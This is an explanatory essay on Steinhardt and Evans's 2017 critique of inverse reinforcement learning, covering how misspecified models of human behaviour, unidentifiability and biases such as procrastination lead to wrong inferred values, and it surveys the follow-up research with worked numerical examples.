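# Evans and Steinhardt's 2017 critique of inverse reinforcement learning

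## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what the 2017 post claimed

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans published the blog post "Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning" in February 2017. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what an agent wants, written as a reward function, from the agent's actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a known reward function and learns good behaviour from it. Steinhardt and Evans argue that an IRL program will get people's values wrong if it relies on a wrong account of how people act, and that this can happen even when the program predicts their actions well.

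Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher. Evans, then at Oxford, had already worked on applying inverse reinforcement learning to people with false beliefs and inconsistent plans. They wrote about it because Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and others had proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values, eventually including ones far more powerful than any person. *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) traces the proposal to papers by Russell and his colleagues from 1998, 2000 and 2015.

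IRL is appealing partly because people are bad at writing down what they want. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) repeat the textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that, when told to clean up as much dirt as possible, dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. A robot that could infer its owner's wishes by watching would not depend on anyone getting the instruction right. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the value alignment problem itself as a form of IRL, a game in which human and robot both receive the human's reward but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is.

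### The inference problem

A commuter driving to work illustrates the terms. The state is her situation at a given moment, such as where the car is and how heavy the traffic is. An action is something she can do there, such as turning left. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action, since a left turn may lead to an open road or a jam. Her policy gives the action she takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Her reward function gives each state or action a number for how much she values it. The number could be positive for arriving, negative for each minute on the road, and perhaps slightly positive for a view of the lake. In the standard set-up, the observer knows the transition probabilities and sees the states and actions, but does not see the reward function.

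Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treated the observed actions as evidence about the reward function R, and Steinhardt and Evans use the same form:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) · ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

Here P(R) is the prior, the plausibility of a reward function before any observation. The product is the likelihood. It has one factor for each observed choice, the probability that a person with reward function R would take action aᵢ in state sᵢ. The behavioural model supplies these probabilities. A reward function alone assigns no probabilities to actions, so whoever builds the system has to assume how people's wants lead to their actions.

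The usual assumption is softmax, or Boltzmann, rationality:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α·Q(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(α·Q(s, a′, R))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to the person. Q(s, a, R) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a now and acts well afterwards, and α measures how reliably she picks the better action. She chooses at random when α = 0, and her chance of error approaches zero as α grows. With two actions whose values differ by 1, she takes the better one 73% of the time at α = 1 and 95% of the time at α = 3. Ramachandran and Amir chose the formula because it fitted their assumption that the person is trying to maximise reward, and because it "is easy to reason with". They also assumed that she is not exploring and that her policy stays fixed over time. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses the same formula.

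The inference can depend heavily on the behavioural model. Suppose the commuter takes a long road past the lake three mornings running, although a shorter road exists. If she only wants to arrive quickly, the short road is better by 1 unit; if she loves the lake, the long road is better by 1 unit. With α = 3, each morning multiplies the odds that she loves the lake by about 20, and three mornings multiply them by about 8,000. But she may not know the short road exists. A behavioural model that included her ignorance would give the long road a probability near 1 whichever reward function she had, so the same data and prior would leave the odds unchanged.

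In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate name the three most common behavioural models in the field as perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation (a relative of softmax). They say the real link between human preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of these. Russell's group agrees with at least part of this. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) call the assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation when the person is still learning how to act. They replace it with models of a learner who improves over time, and prove that some inference methods then have guarantees and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

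### Misspecified models

The statistical half of the argument comes from a companion post, Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, which considers a model with parameters θ that predicts an output y from an input x. The model is well-specified if some setting of θ matches the process that produced the data, and misspecified otherwise. Training normally picks the θ that best predicts the observed data. Under some technical conditions, this recovers the true θ of a well-specified model as the data grow without limit. If the model is misspecified, there is no true θ, and it is unclear what a correct answer would be.

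His illustration is a straight line fitted to a curve. Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) works through a case of this kind, in which y equals x² plus random noise. The best-fitting line depends entirely on where the values of x happen to lie:

| Range of x in the data | Best line with unlimited data | Line's prediction at x = 3 (true average: 9) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | y = 1/3 | 0.33 |
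| 0 to 1 | y = x − 1/6 | 2.83 |
| −1 to 0 | y = −x − 1/6 | −3.17 |

So the same curve yields a slope of 0, +1 or −1. Ding derives these lines from the full distribution, not from a sample, so an analyst with infinitely many observations would find them too. Each line also predicts fairly well over the range of inputs it was fitted to. Between 0 and 1, the line typically misses the curve by about 0.07, while the noise in Ding's example has a standard deviation of 1, so the analyst would need a lot of data to notice that the line is wrong. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, show that, in general, whenever the true relation is not linear, the fitted slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs, even when the data contain no noise. They conclude that such a slope describes a particular population of data and is not a constant of the process that produced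 it.

Values raise a further difficulty because they are a latent variable, a quantity in the model that nobody observes. Economists who study consumer choice similarly observe a shopper's circumstances and her purchase, and posit a utility function that links the two. Unlike the slope of the line, her preferences may well have a true value even when the model is wrong. Steinhardt warns that a model can fit the purchases well and contain a variable labeled "utility function" without that variable matching what the shopper wants.

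He gives the example of drinks. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data cover only price, quantity and the attributes of the drink, not the temperature. The fitted model can go wrong in several ways. It may attribute the effect of the weather to something that varies with it, so that if a shop runs its discounts in summer, the analyst concludes that discounts make people want cold drinks. Its estimates of utility may become less certain to account for variation it can't explain. Or it may estimate that the drinks are closer in utility, so that random error can account for the switching. For example, suppose a shopper buys iced tea on 95% of warm days and hot tea on 95% of cold days, and half the days are warm. Without temperatures, the data show her buying each drink half the time, so a softmax model assigns both the same utility. It predicts her yearly purchases exactly but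 treats her as indifferent, when she has strong preferences that depend on the weather.

Steinhardt proposes judging a value of θ, or an inferred utility function, by whether it predicts well across many counterfactual situations, including those that some intervention would bring about, and not only in situations like the training data. The indifferent tea drinker would fail this test in a heat wave. To pass, a utility function would have to match the real one in every respect that could affect behaviour in some situation. This is much more demanding than accuracy on past data, and Steinhardt concedes that it is less clear how to train a model to meet it, since most of the counterfactual situations never occur. The test also cannot detect a value that would not show in behaviour at all, and the post with Evans gives the example of a smoker with such a value.

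### Overfitting, too little data and identifiability

Readers of a later republication of the companion post doubted that misspecification was a separate problem. Steinhardt had also used the correlation between margarine consumption and the divorce rate to show that a good predictor need not be a cause. One reader objected that this correlation is a coincidence found by searching through enough data, and that relying on it is ordinary overfitting. That seems right. More years of data would probably eliminate the correlation, so it is a poor example of an error that persists with unlimited data. The straight line does show such an error, because its slope is wrong even without sampling error.

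Another reader argued that the trouble lies in limited data and cited their own paper, *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (Narang, Muthukumar and Sahai, 2021). The learner in that paper has a model family that contains the true function, and its training labels contain no errors. In the simplest case, every label is +1, and the learner fits the points with a sum of waves that has far more frequencies than there are points. The fitted function is slightly above zero almost everywhere, so its sign is nearly always right, but it dips below zero near the training points. As the number of points n grows, the ordinary error rate falls to 0, while the error rate against an adversary who may shift each input by about 1/n can rise to 1.

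This example shows that a model can predict well while its inferred function is badly wrong, even without misspecification, so Steinhardt's account does not describe the only way this can happen. But the objection also requires that misspecification is itself a shortage of data, and the example does not support that. In the asymptotic analysis by Narang and colleagues, the number of waves always far exceeds the number of points. If the number of waves is fixed, enough error-free points will identify the true function, whereas a straight line fitted to a parabola stays wrong however many points are added.

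Richer data can still expose the misfit. One commenter expected a capable AI system to notice that the line fit poorly, try other curves and settle on the quadratic. This would work for the parabola, since the errors form a visible pattern once x covers a wide enough range. It is less reassuring for human values. The analyst can check a curve against observations of y, but cannot observe a person's reward function to check the inferred one, and a wrong reward function combined with a wrong behavioural model may fit the person's actions well.

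Lack of identifiability is a separate problem, which arises when several reward functions explain the behaviour equally well. Given the behavioural model, even unlimited data would not single one out. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Russell that brought IRL into machine learning, begins by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an agent that keeps returning to a state from which it moves at random to one of three states. A high reward at any of the three would explain this behaviour, so they compute a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single answer.

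Steinhardt and Evans describe identification problems as related to misspecification but "not the same thing". If the lake road also passes the commuter's favourite bakery, an observer has an identification problem, because he cannot tell which of the two she likes however many ordinary mornings he watches. The posterior stays divided, but the observer can see this and look for a better experiment, such as watching her on a day when the bakery is closed. If she does not know the short road and the observer assumes that she does, his model is misspecified, and he will become more certain of a false conclusion with every trip. Widening the behavioural model to allow for ignorance removes the false certainty, but it leaves him with two explanations for the same route and no way to choose between them from the route alone.

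### The claims about people

In their joint post, Steinhardt and Evans apply this to human behaviour and identify three things an observer may get wrong about a person. The first is what actions she can take. An observer who thinks she has an option she lacks may conclude that she dislikes it. The second is her information. If she knows more or less than the observer supposes, she can seem to want something else. The third is her long-term plans. She may take unrewarding steps for years toward a goal that lies outside the period of observation. They expect other sources of error too.

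Evans and Steinhardt also make a claim that doesn't depend on any of these mistakes: predicting what people do is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning what they value. They write that standard IRL would miss a person's true values even with data from endless random counterfactual situations. This goes further than the companion post, which proposed prediction across counterfactuals as the solution.

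Evans and Steinhardt still judged that IRL "is a promising route to consider", and they wanted researchers to anticipate these failures and deal with them. They saw a real advantage in IRL because it can potentially use any record of human behaviour as data, whereas supervised learning needs people to label examples for each task.

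## Wrong assumptions about people's options, knowledge and biases

### Options

If an observer wrongly believes that a train runs past the commuter's house, he will conclude from her driving that she dislikes trains.

A researcher may also misjudge what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a program that learns from a video of two pilots, one of whom is attacked and hits back by reflex. A deliberate blow would be evidence of what he values, but a reflex may not be. A program that uses ready-made software to label actions will classify the blow however that software does. More video would not correct a mistake, because video doesn't show the mental process that separates a choice from a reflex. Steinhardt and Evans therefore expected IRL to have difficulty using films and history books. They considered records of clicks and scrolling more promising, though these exclude people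 who seldom use computers and many preferences about physical activities.

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020), Freedman, Shah and Dragan cite the post and study what happens when a robot is wrong about a person's options. They begin with a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because she does not notice a cheaper, fuller one. A robot that assumes she compared the two will learn that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

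Their experiments took place in simulation, on 20×20 grids with patches of lava and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person showed the robot the best path from a limited set. The robot then inferred her reward function with a softmax model, once using her true set of options and once using a wrong one. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by relying on the wrong set. Freedman and colleagues ran 24 trials for each kind of error:

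| Where the best path lies | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Smaller than hers | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Larger than hers | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Partly overlaps hers | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Larger than hers | 0.228 |
| Only in the robot's set | Partly overlaps hers | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, so a wrong set often did no harm. When the best path lay in both sets, the errors also did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average harm is zero if the person would choose the same path from either set and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped. Whenever an error hurts, swapping the two sets makes it help by the same amount, so the effects cancel.

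The severe failures came when the person could not take the best path but the robot assumed she could. The largest loss was 24.7 points. The worst inferences arise when she chose the worst of the paths the robot assumed she could take. The robot then concludes that she wants the opposite of what she really wants, such as a long walk through lava. The same applies to the peanut shopper, who bought the worse of the two packs the robot thought she had compared. The post's warning about unavailable actions therefore matters most when the person would have preferred the action she could not take.

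These averages come from random sets of options, so they do not show how often people's real blind spots cause severe errors. Freedman and colleagues tested one realistic blind spot on a fifth grid. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might because the word "goal" suggests an end, and so overlooked a path that avoided the lava. The regret was 0.666, a third of the value of the goal. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst kind of error less likely.

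### Knowledge

Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knows the opening hours cannot easily explain the trip by saying she wants coffee, so he infers another motive, such as wanting to go for a walk.

In an example with invented numbers, suppose the observer initially thinks a person is equally likely to want coffee or a walk, and that she would come this way half the time if she wanted a walk. If she knows the café is closed, she would come this way only 5% of the time if she wanted coffee, so after seeing her trip the observer should think a walk 10 times as likely as coffee. If she thinks the café is open, she would come this way 95% of the time if she wanted coffee, so coffee is almost twice as likely as a walk. An observer who thinks the two beliefs equally likely learns nothing about her preference from the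 trip, because the chance that she would come this way for coffee averages 50%, the same as for a walk.

Their next example is someone who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. She may believe that it works, in which case she wants a cure, not this drug in particular. She may have picked up the wrong pill and want a different one. Or she may want this drug for its side effects. To help her, an assistant would have to correct her belief, hand her another bottle or order a refill, depending on which explanation is true.

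Forgetting causes a similar problem. If someone repeatedly resets her passwords because she forgets them, a program that records her keystrokes may infer that the repeated resets are intentional. The usual models of belief do not capture well how people remember some strings of characters and forget others.

One remedy is to infer people's false beliefs along with their rewards. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this for people who are wrong about the effects of their actions, like a driver who skids because she misjudges an icy road. Their method first uses a person's actions in tasks with known reward functions to find the beliefs that would make those actions close to optimal. It then keeps those beliefs fixed while inferring the person's reward function in new tasks. In a simulated grid, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of a person with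 false beliefs, while the two-stage method succeeded. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Reddy and colleagues then tested the first stage on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down between two flags. The players crashed often, and their steering would have made more sense in a slower game. The program worked out where each player expected a thruster to take the craft, and chose the action that would really take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

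The researchers knew that the players wanted to land between the flags, but in the example of the closed café, the observer doesn't know what the person wants or what she believes. Reddy and colleagues report that when the rewards are unknown, learning the correct beliefs is usually too difficult for their method.

### Biases

The post's main simulation is about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, which has a utility of −1 (w = −1), or relaxes, which has a utility of 0. Working brings a later reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, depending on whether R was large enough to make the work worthwhile, but Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth.

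Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice. The first assumes that she is rational apart from an unknown amount of softmax noise. The second adds hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After Alice has waited six days, the first model assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, which would mean that she doesn't care enough about the task to do it. When she works on the last day, the model's estimate of R jumps back to just above its starting value, because the model can explain the whole sequence only if she acts largely at random. The second model never assigns a high probability to her not caring enough.

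A small calculation, which is an added illustration and not part of the post, shows how someone who cares can still wait. Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+kt). Let k = 1, and let Alice receive a reward of 2.5 one day after she works. Each morning she compares two plans:

Work today: −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25

Work tomorrow: −1/2 + 2.5/3 ≈ 0.33

She prefers tomorrow, so she relaxes. If she is naive, meaning she does not foresee changing her mind, she expects to work the next day. The next morning the same calculation applies and she puts the task off again. On the ninth day she can no longer postpone it, and since 0.25 is better than nothing, she works. Without discounting, she would gain 1.5 from the task and start at once.

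More generally, ignoring the tiny penalty for delay, a naive Alice waits until the last day and then works whenever R is between 1+k and 1+2k. An observer who knows that k = 1 can therefore infer that R is between 2 and 3, but this inference depends on knowing k, because k = 10 and R = 15 would produce the same nine days.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already built a model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise together. It allows for both naive discounters and sophisticated ones, who foresee their own weakness and may take a detour to avoid temptation. In one test, an agent eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoids a donut shop. A model without time inconsistency infers that he prefers donuts and treats the café trip as noise.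 Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that he prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues had no true preference to check the model's inference against, so they asked 50 people, of whom 54% also chose the café. They reported a 95% margin of ±7 percentage points, but that is roughly one standard error for a sample of 50. The 95% margin is about ±14, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still suggests that many people do not simply assume that others prefer whatever they choose most often. In another experiment, people who knew that the agent had accurate information rated temptation as the best explanation for a similar trip. When he might have been misinformed, people more often suggested a false belief or an ordinary preference. People thus faced the same ambiguity as the model, and Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard than human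 judgement.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, tested IRL on simulated people whose goals he had set, so he could check the results. Each person has an impulsive system that likes donuts and a deliberate system that prefers kale smoothies and incurs a penalty when it overrules the impulsive one. Peysakhovich counts the deliberate system's goals as the person's true ones. Standard IRL inferred that these people liked donuts, even when given plentiful data and their true discount rates, because they ate donuts when they started close to them. The correct two-system model recovered their goals. Of two models that were wrong about whether the impulsive system foresees being overruled, one recovered the right order of preferences and the other failed as standard IRL had.

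### Learning the bias from data

Nobody has a full list of human biases, so researchers have tried to learn them from behaviour. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, cite the post on the danger of assuming the wrong bias. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function and her surroundings into a policy. The biases are part of the planner, which a neural network learns to imitate.

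This requires a further assumption, since any reward function can explain any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. Shah and colleagues tried two. The first was that the rewards behind some demonstrations are known. The network learned the planner from 7,000 of these demonstrations, then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 others. The second was that people are close to rational. The network first learned to imitate a perfect planner, and training then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. In both cases, Shah and colleagues also assumed that a person plans in the same way in every task, which they call a strong assumption.

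They tested the methods on simulated demonstrators in 14×14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. One demonstrator was rational and five had biases: naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. Each had one version with random errors and one without, making 12 in all. The table gives the share of the maximum reward earned by planning with each method's inferred reward function. It also gives each method's accuracy in predicting the error-free rational demonstrator's actions after the walls had moved.

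| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 demonstrators | Actions predicted, rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a rational person | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume softmax rationality | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, but the network planned imprecisely. When the demonstrator was rational and made no errors, an exact planning calculation achieved 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact calculation also achieved at least 96% with four of the five biased demonstrators who made no random errors, although it ignored their biases. In these grids, a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, however odd her route. The exact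 calculation did much worse with most of the demonstrators who made random errors, and achieved only 8.7% with the one who was otherwise rational. A wrong assumption about random errors could therefore do more damage here than ignoring a bias, though how much a bias matters depends on the task.

The method in the last row of the table predicted actions best, but the reward functions it inferred were almost worthless. This result is the closest to the post's warning. Rohin Shah explained to Filan (2020), who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that this method finds a planner and a reward function that together produce the right behaviour, while the reward function by itself is more or less arbitrary.

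Shah also told Filan that he had come to see softmax rationality as a fairly reasonable default, since it gives every action some probability and better actions more. But he expected it to lead to the wrong reward function when people make systematic mistakes, because a mistake that someone makes every time looks like a preference.

### What a correct model can recover

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much assuming softmax rationality by default harms inference. They simulated eight departures from rationality in 20 small random environments, and calculated exactly how likely an observer should think each of 64 possible reward functions was, given a person's behaviour. An observer who assumed softmax rationality when the person had a systematic bias could end up further from the truth than if he had ignored her behaviour and kept his prior. He often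 did much better if he assumed the right kind of bias, even if he got its strength wrong.

Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about her reward function than a rational one, if the observer models her correctly. This held for seven of the eight departures from rationality, at some strength. Their clearest example is a simulated driver merging into traffic, who has one of four possible reward functions. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whichever reward function she has, so the observer gains only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39. A driver who plans only three steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if she cares enough about speed. Her behaviour yields 0.696 units, about as much as cutting the four candidates to two. Alice's procrastination is also informative. A rational Alice would work on the first day for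 any R above 1, but an observer who knows how the real Alice discounts can infer from her delay that R is between 2 and 3. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that using this extra information requires a precise model of the bias.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that even a perfect model of how people choose can leave too much about their preferences undetermined. Exponential discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by γᵗ, is the only kind that never makes people reverse their plans. Hyperbolic discounting weights it by 1/(1 + kt) instead. In the paper's example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. With k = 1, a hyperbolic discounter values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 =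 1, so it looks worth starting. When the time comes to exercise, she values doing so at −16 + 30/2 = −1 and prefers to go home. A naive person doesn't foresee this reversal, so she buys the membership and does not use it, while a sophisticated person foresees it and never buys one.

Skalse and Abate show that in nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, an observer generally cannot work out what such a person would do if she were more patient, even if he knows exactly how she discounts and has unlimited data on her behaviour. Working this out would be a natural way for an assistant to help her. If the more patient version of her weights rewards one step away differently relative to immediate rewards, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same observed behaviour but a different policy for the patient version.

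The gym example shows how this can happen. In an alternative set of rewards, which is not in the paper, buying the membership is worth +13, exercising −44 and going home from the gym −28, while the benefits are still worth 30. The hyperbolic discounter again values the full plan at 13 − 44/2 + 30/3 = 1, and at the door she again values exercising 1 less than going home. She therefore behaves the same way under both sets of rewards, and makes softmax errors equally often. But a person who did not discount would value the full plan at +13 under the original rewards, so she should exercise, and at −1 under the alternative, so she should never join.

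Chan and colleagues' observer had a much easier task because he chose from a short list of reward functions, whereas the theorem allows any reward function. A prior could assign the alternative gym rewards a low probability, since few people would give up 28 points to avoid going home. But her behaviour fits both kinds of reward, so the choice between getting her to exercise and keeping her away from the gym would then depend on the prior.

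## Why predicting people well does not reveal their values

### Long-term plans

Suppose someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach an important goal on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans point out that a program based on the assumption that she enjoys dull work will predict her behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A program based on her actual goal could be right every day, but even minor errors about how she pursues it could bring its accuracy below 99%. In that case, training that rewards only accurate prediction will favor the program that is wrong about her values.

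The calculation below, which is not from the post, illustrates how small those errors can be. The log score is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to what actually happened, so a score closer to zero is better. One model assumes that she enjoys dull work. The other two use her actual goal and the softmax formula, with each correct step worth 1 more than the alternative, but they differ in the probability they assign to her taking the correct step.

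| Model | Probability given to what she did | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoys dull work | 99% on days 1–99, 1% on day 100 | −5.60 |
| True goal, α = 3 | 95.3% every day | −4.86 |
| True goal, α = 2 | 88.1% every day | −12.69 |

The model with the true goal predicts worse than its rival if it gives each observed action a probability below about 94.6%. At α = 2, an observer who started with equal confidence in the two models would end up about 1,200 times as confident in the model in which she enjoys dull work as in the one with the true goal. The threshold rises for longer plans, reaching about 99.2% over 1,000 days against a rival that gives dull work a probability of 99.9%. A program that could adjust α would soon correct this error, but it might have no setting that would correct a mistake about which tasks serve the goal.

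The wrong model fails once a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts she will keep doing the dull work. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to predictions that seem closely tied to the reward function, but this requires some idea of which predictions those are.

Records of behaviour also seldom cover a plan through to its end. Internet services mostly hold short snapshots of many people, which Steinhardt and Evans compare to election polls that sample different voters each time. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points after a speech, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away. Similarly, two people who act differently at the same moment may have different plans or be at different stages of the same one. Google and Facebook have long records of individuals, but only of what those people do online. Such a record might show a student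 reading course notes most days but omit the exam she passed and the internship she got as a result.

Rohin Shah, in his introduction to a republication of Steinhardt and Evans's post, notes that the lack of long records would not matter if the observer had a person's entire policy. That policy would specify what she does in every situation, including on day 100 and on any day when a shortcut appears. Even a complete record of her life would not contain the entire policy, because she encounters only a fraction of the situations she could be in.

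More detailed data might help identify people's goals. A student working toward an exam studies differently from someone who reads for pleasure, so a model with the right goal should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans call this a reasonable objection but respond with an example from language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, with phrases nested inside phrases. Yet the models that best predicted the next word treated text essentially as a sequence, and models with built-in trees did worse or at least were not widely adopted. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that the trees matter only in uncommon sentences with long or nested dependencies, and that a correct account of people's plans might likewise improve prediction too little for a model that includes it to outperform the others.

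Language models have changed a great deal since that 2017 argument. The leading ones are still trained to predict text without hand-built parse trees, which fits the observation that designers can do without them. But these models also write long, grammatical passages, so they must handle many of the nested sentences that seemed too rare to matter. A powerful enough predictor of people might similarly have to represent their long-term goals. Finding those goals inside the predictor would be a further problem, because nobody could check them the way linguists check a proposed sentence structure against speakers' judgements.

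### Behaviour that fits opposite values

Better data would solve some of these problems, but Steinhardt and Evans think it would not be enough in the case of Bob, a long-term smoker. Bob would keep smoking even if a universally effective anti-smoking treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or thinks he would relapse anyway. Steinhardt and Evans would still expect an AI assistant not to promote his habit, for example by offering him cigarettes at random moments. They don't consider this restraint paternalistic, because the assistant would not be imposing someone else's values on him.

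Bob may smoke because he values smoking, or because he is addicted and does not value it. If both theories assign the same probability to everything he does, observing him does not change the odds between them. An observer who starts out 70% sure that Bob values smoking will still be 70% sure however many cigarettes he smokes. Data from counterfactual situations, which Steinhardt's companion post proposed as the remedy, would not help, since "Bob values smoking" predicts his behavior in those situations well too.

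The example may not be as strong as this. If Bob smokes because he denies the risks, he might quit in a counterfactual where he accepted them. Steinhardt and Evans mention a related proposal to treat the choices people make after enough reflection as a reliable sign of their values. But Bob might accept the risks, reflect for a month and still smoke because he is addicted. Even if he quit after reflection, an observer would have to assume that this choice shows what he values and that his earlier ones do not, because his behaviour alone cannot establish it.

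### Revising the model until it fits

A capable learner might revise a bad behavioural model until it matched the data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why this would not be enough to reveal a person's values. They assume that the learner already knows the person's complete policy π, so it can predict her perfectly and would learn nothing more by watching her. It must then split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p, as in Shah and colleagues' experiments. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

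Since an unrestricted planner can make any reward function fit, many of these pairs are useless. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three simple ones, which for Bob would mean the following:

- Bob values nothing, and his planner produces his usual behaviour regardless.
- Bob gets a reward of 1 for whatever he actually does in each state and 0 for anything else, and he always picks the action with the highest immediate reward. He is perfectly rational and values every cigarette.
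- Bob gets a reward of −1 for whatever he does and 0 for anything else, and he always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Running the planner on the reward function yields π, so a program for any pair that fits can be at most slightly shorter than the shortest program for π. The three pairs above need only that program and a few more lines, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

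The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex. It has to specify how strong each bias is and why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It also has to include answers to questions that people from different cultures disagree about, and that one person may change her mind about. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments.

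Simplicity also fails for a reason that does not depend on the conjecture. Suppose we take the true pair (p, R), reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it plans. The new pair produces exactly the same behaviour and its program is about as long, but its rewards are the opposite of what the person wants. So even if the true pair were very simple, simplicity would give little reason to prefer it to the reversed pair, and an assistant that acted on the reversed rewards would work against her.

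These results hold only for a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest possible program, but they would have to know the true pair first.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about the planner or the rewards that the learner cannot deduce from observation. They infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. They also consider a nearly rational planner a promising starting point, which Shah and colleagues later used in the grid experiments described above.

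### How much harm a small error does

Researchers must therefore assume part of the behavioural model, and the model will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) think that researchers will never realistically remove all misspecification, except possibly in very narrow domains (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). IRL could still work if a nearly correct model led to nearly correct values. Two groups have studied whether it does and reached different conclusions.

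Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe a reward function by parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal, and the learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its model of the human. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log score lost by predicting with the assumed model instead of the true one. They measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

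Their first theorem shows that, for any dataset and any assumed model with continuous actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward function, yet the reward inferred from that behaviour is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. She follows the softmax model exactly, except that when θ is near 0 she greatly overvalues a tiny interval around the number 1. If the observer sees her pick 1, he infers that θ is near 1 when it is near 0. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, since the person's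 bias has to affect exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

Their second theorem gives a guarantee if behaviour is strongly log-concave in θ. This means that, for each action, the logarithm of its probability follows a curve that bends downward as θ changes, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. Then:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence of the model from the person

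With unlimited data, the assumed model's average log score at the true θ falls short of the best possible score by the model's divergence from the person, so no other θ can improve on it by more than that. If the best-fitting θ is a distance d from the true one, the curvature means that it scores better by at least (c/2)·d². So d² is at most 2/c times the divergence, and halving the divergence halves this bound. If c is tiny, the bound allows a large error in θ even when the model is very accurate.

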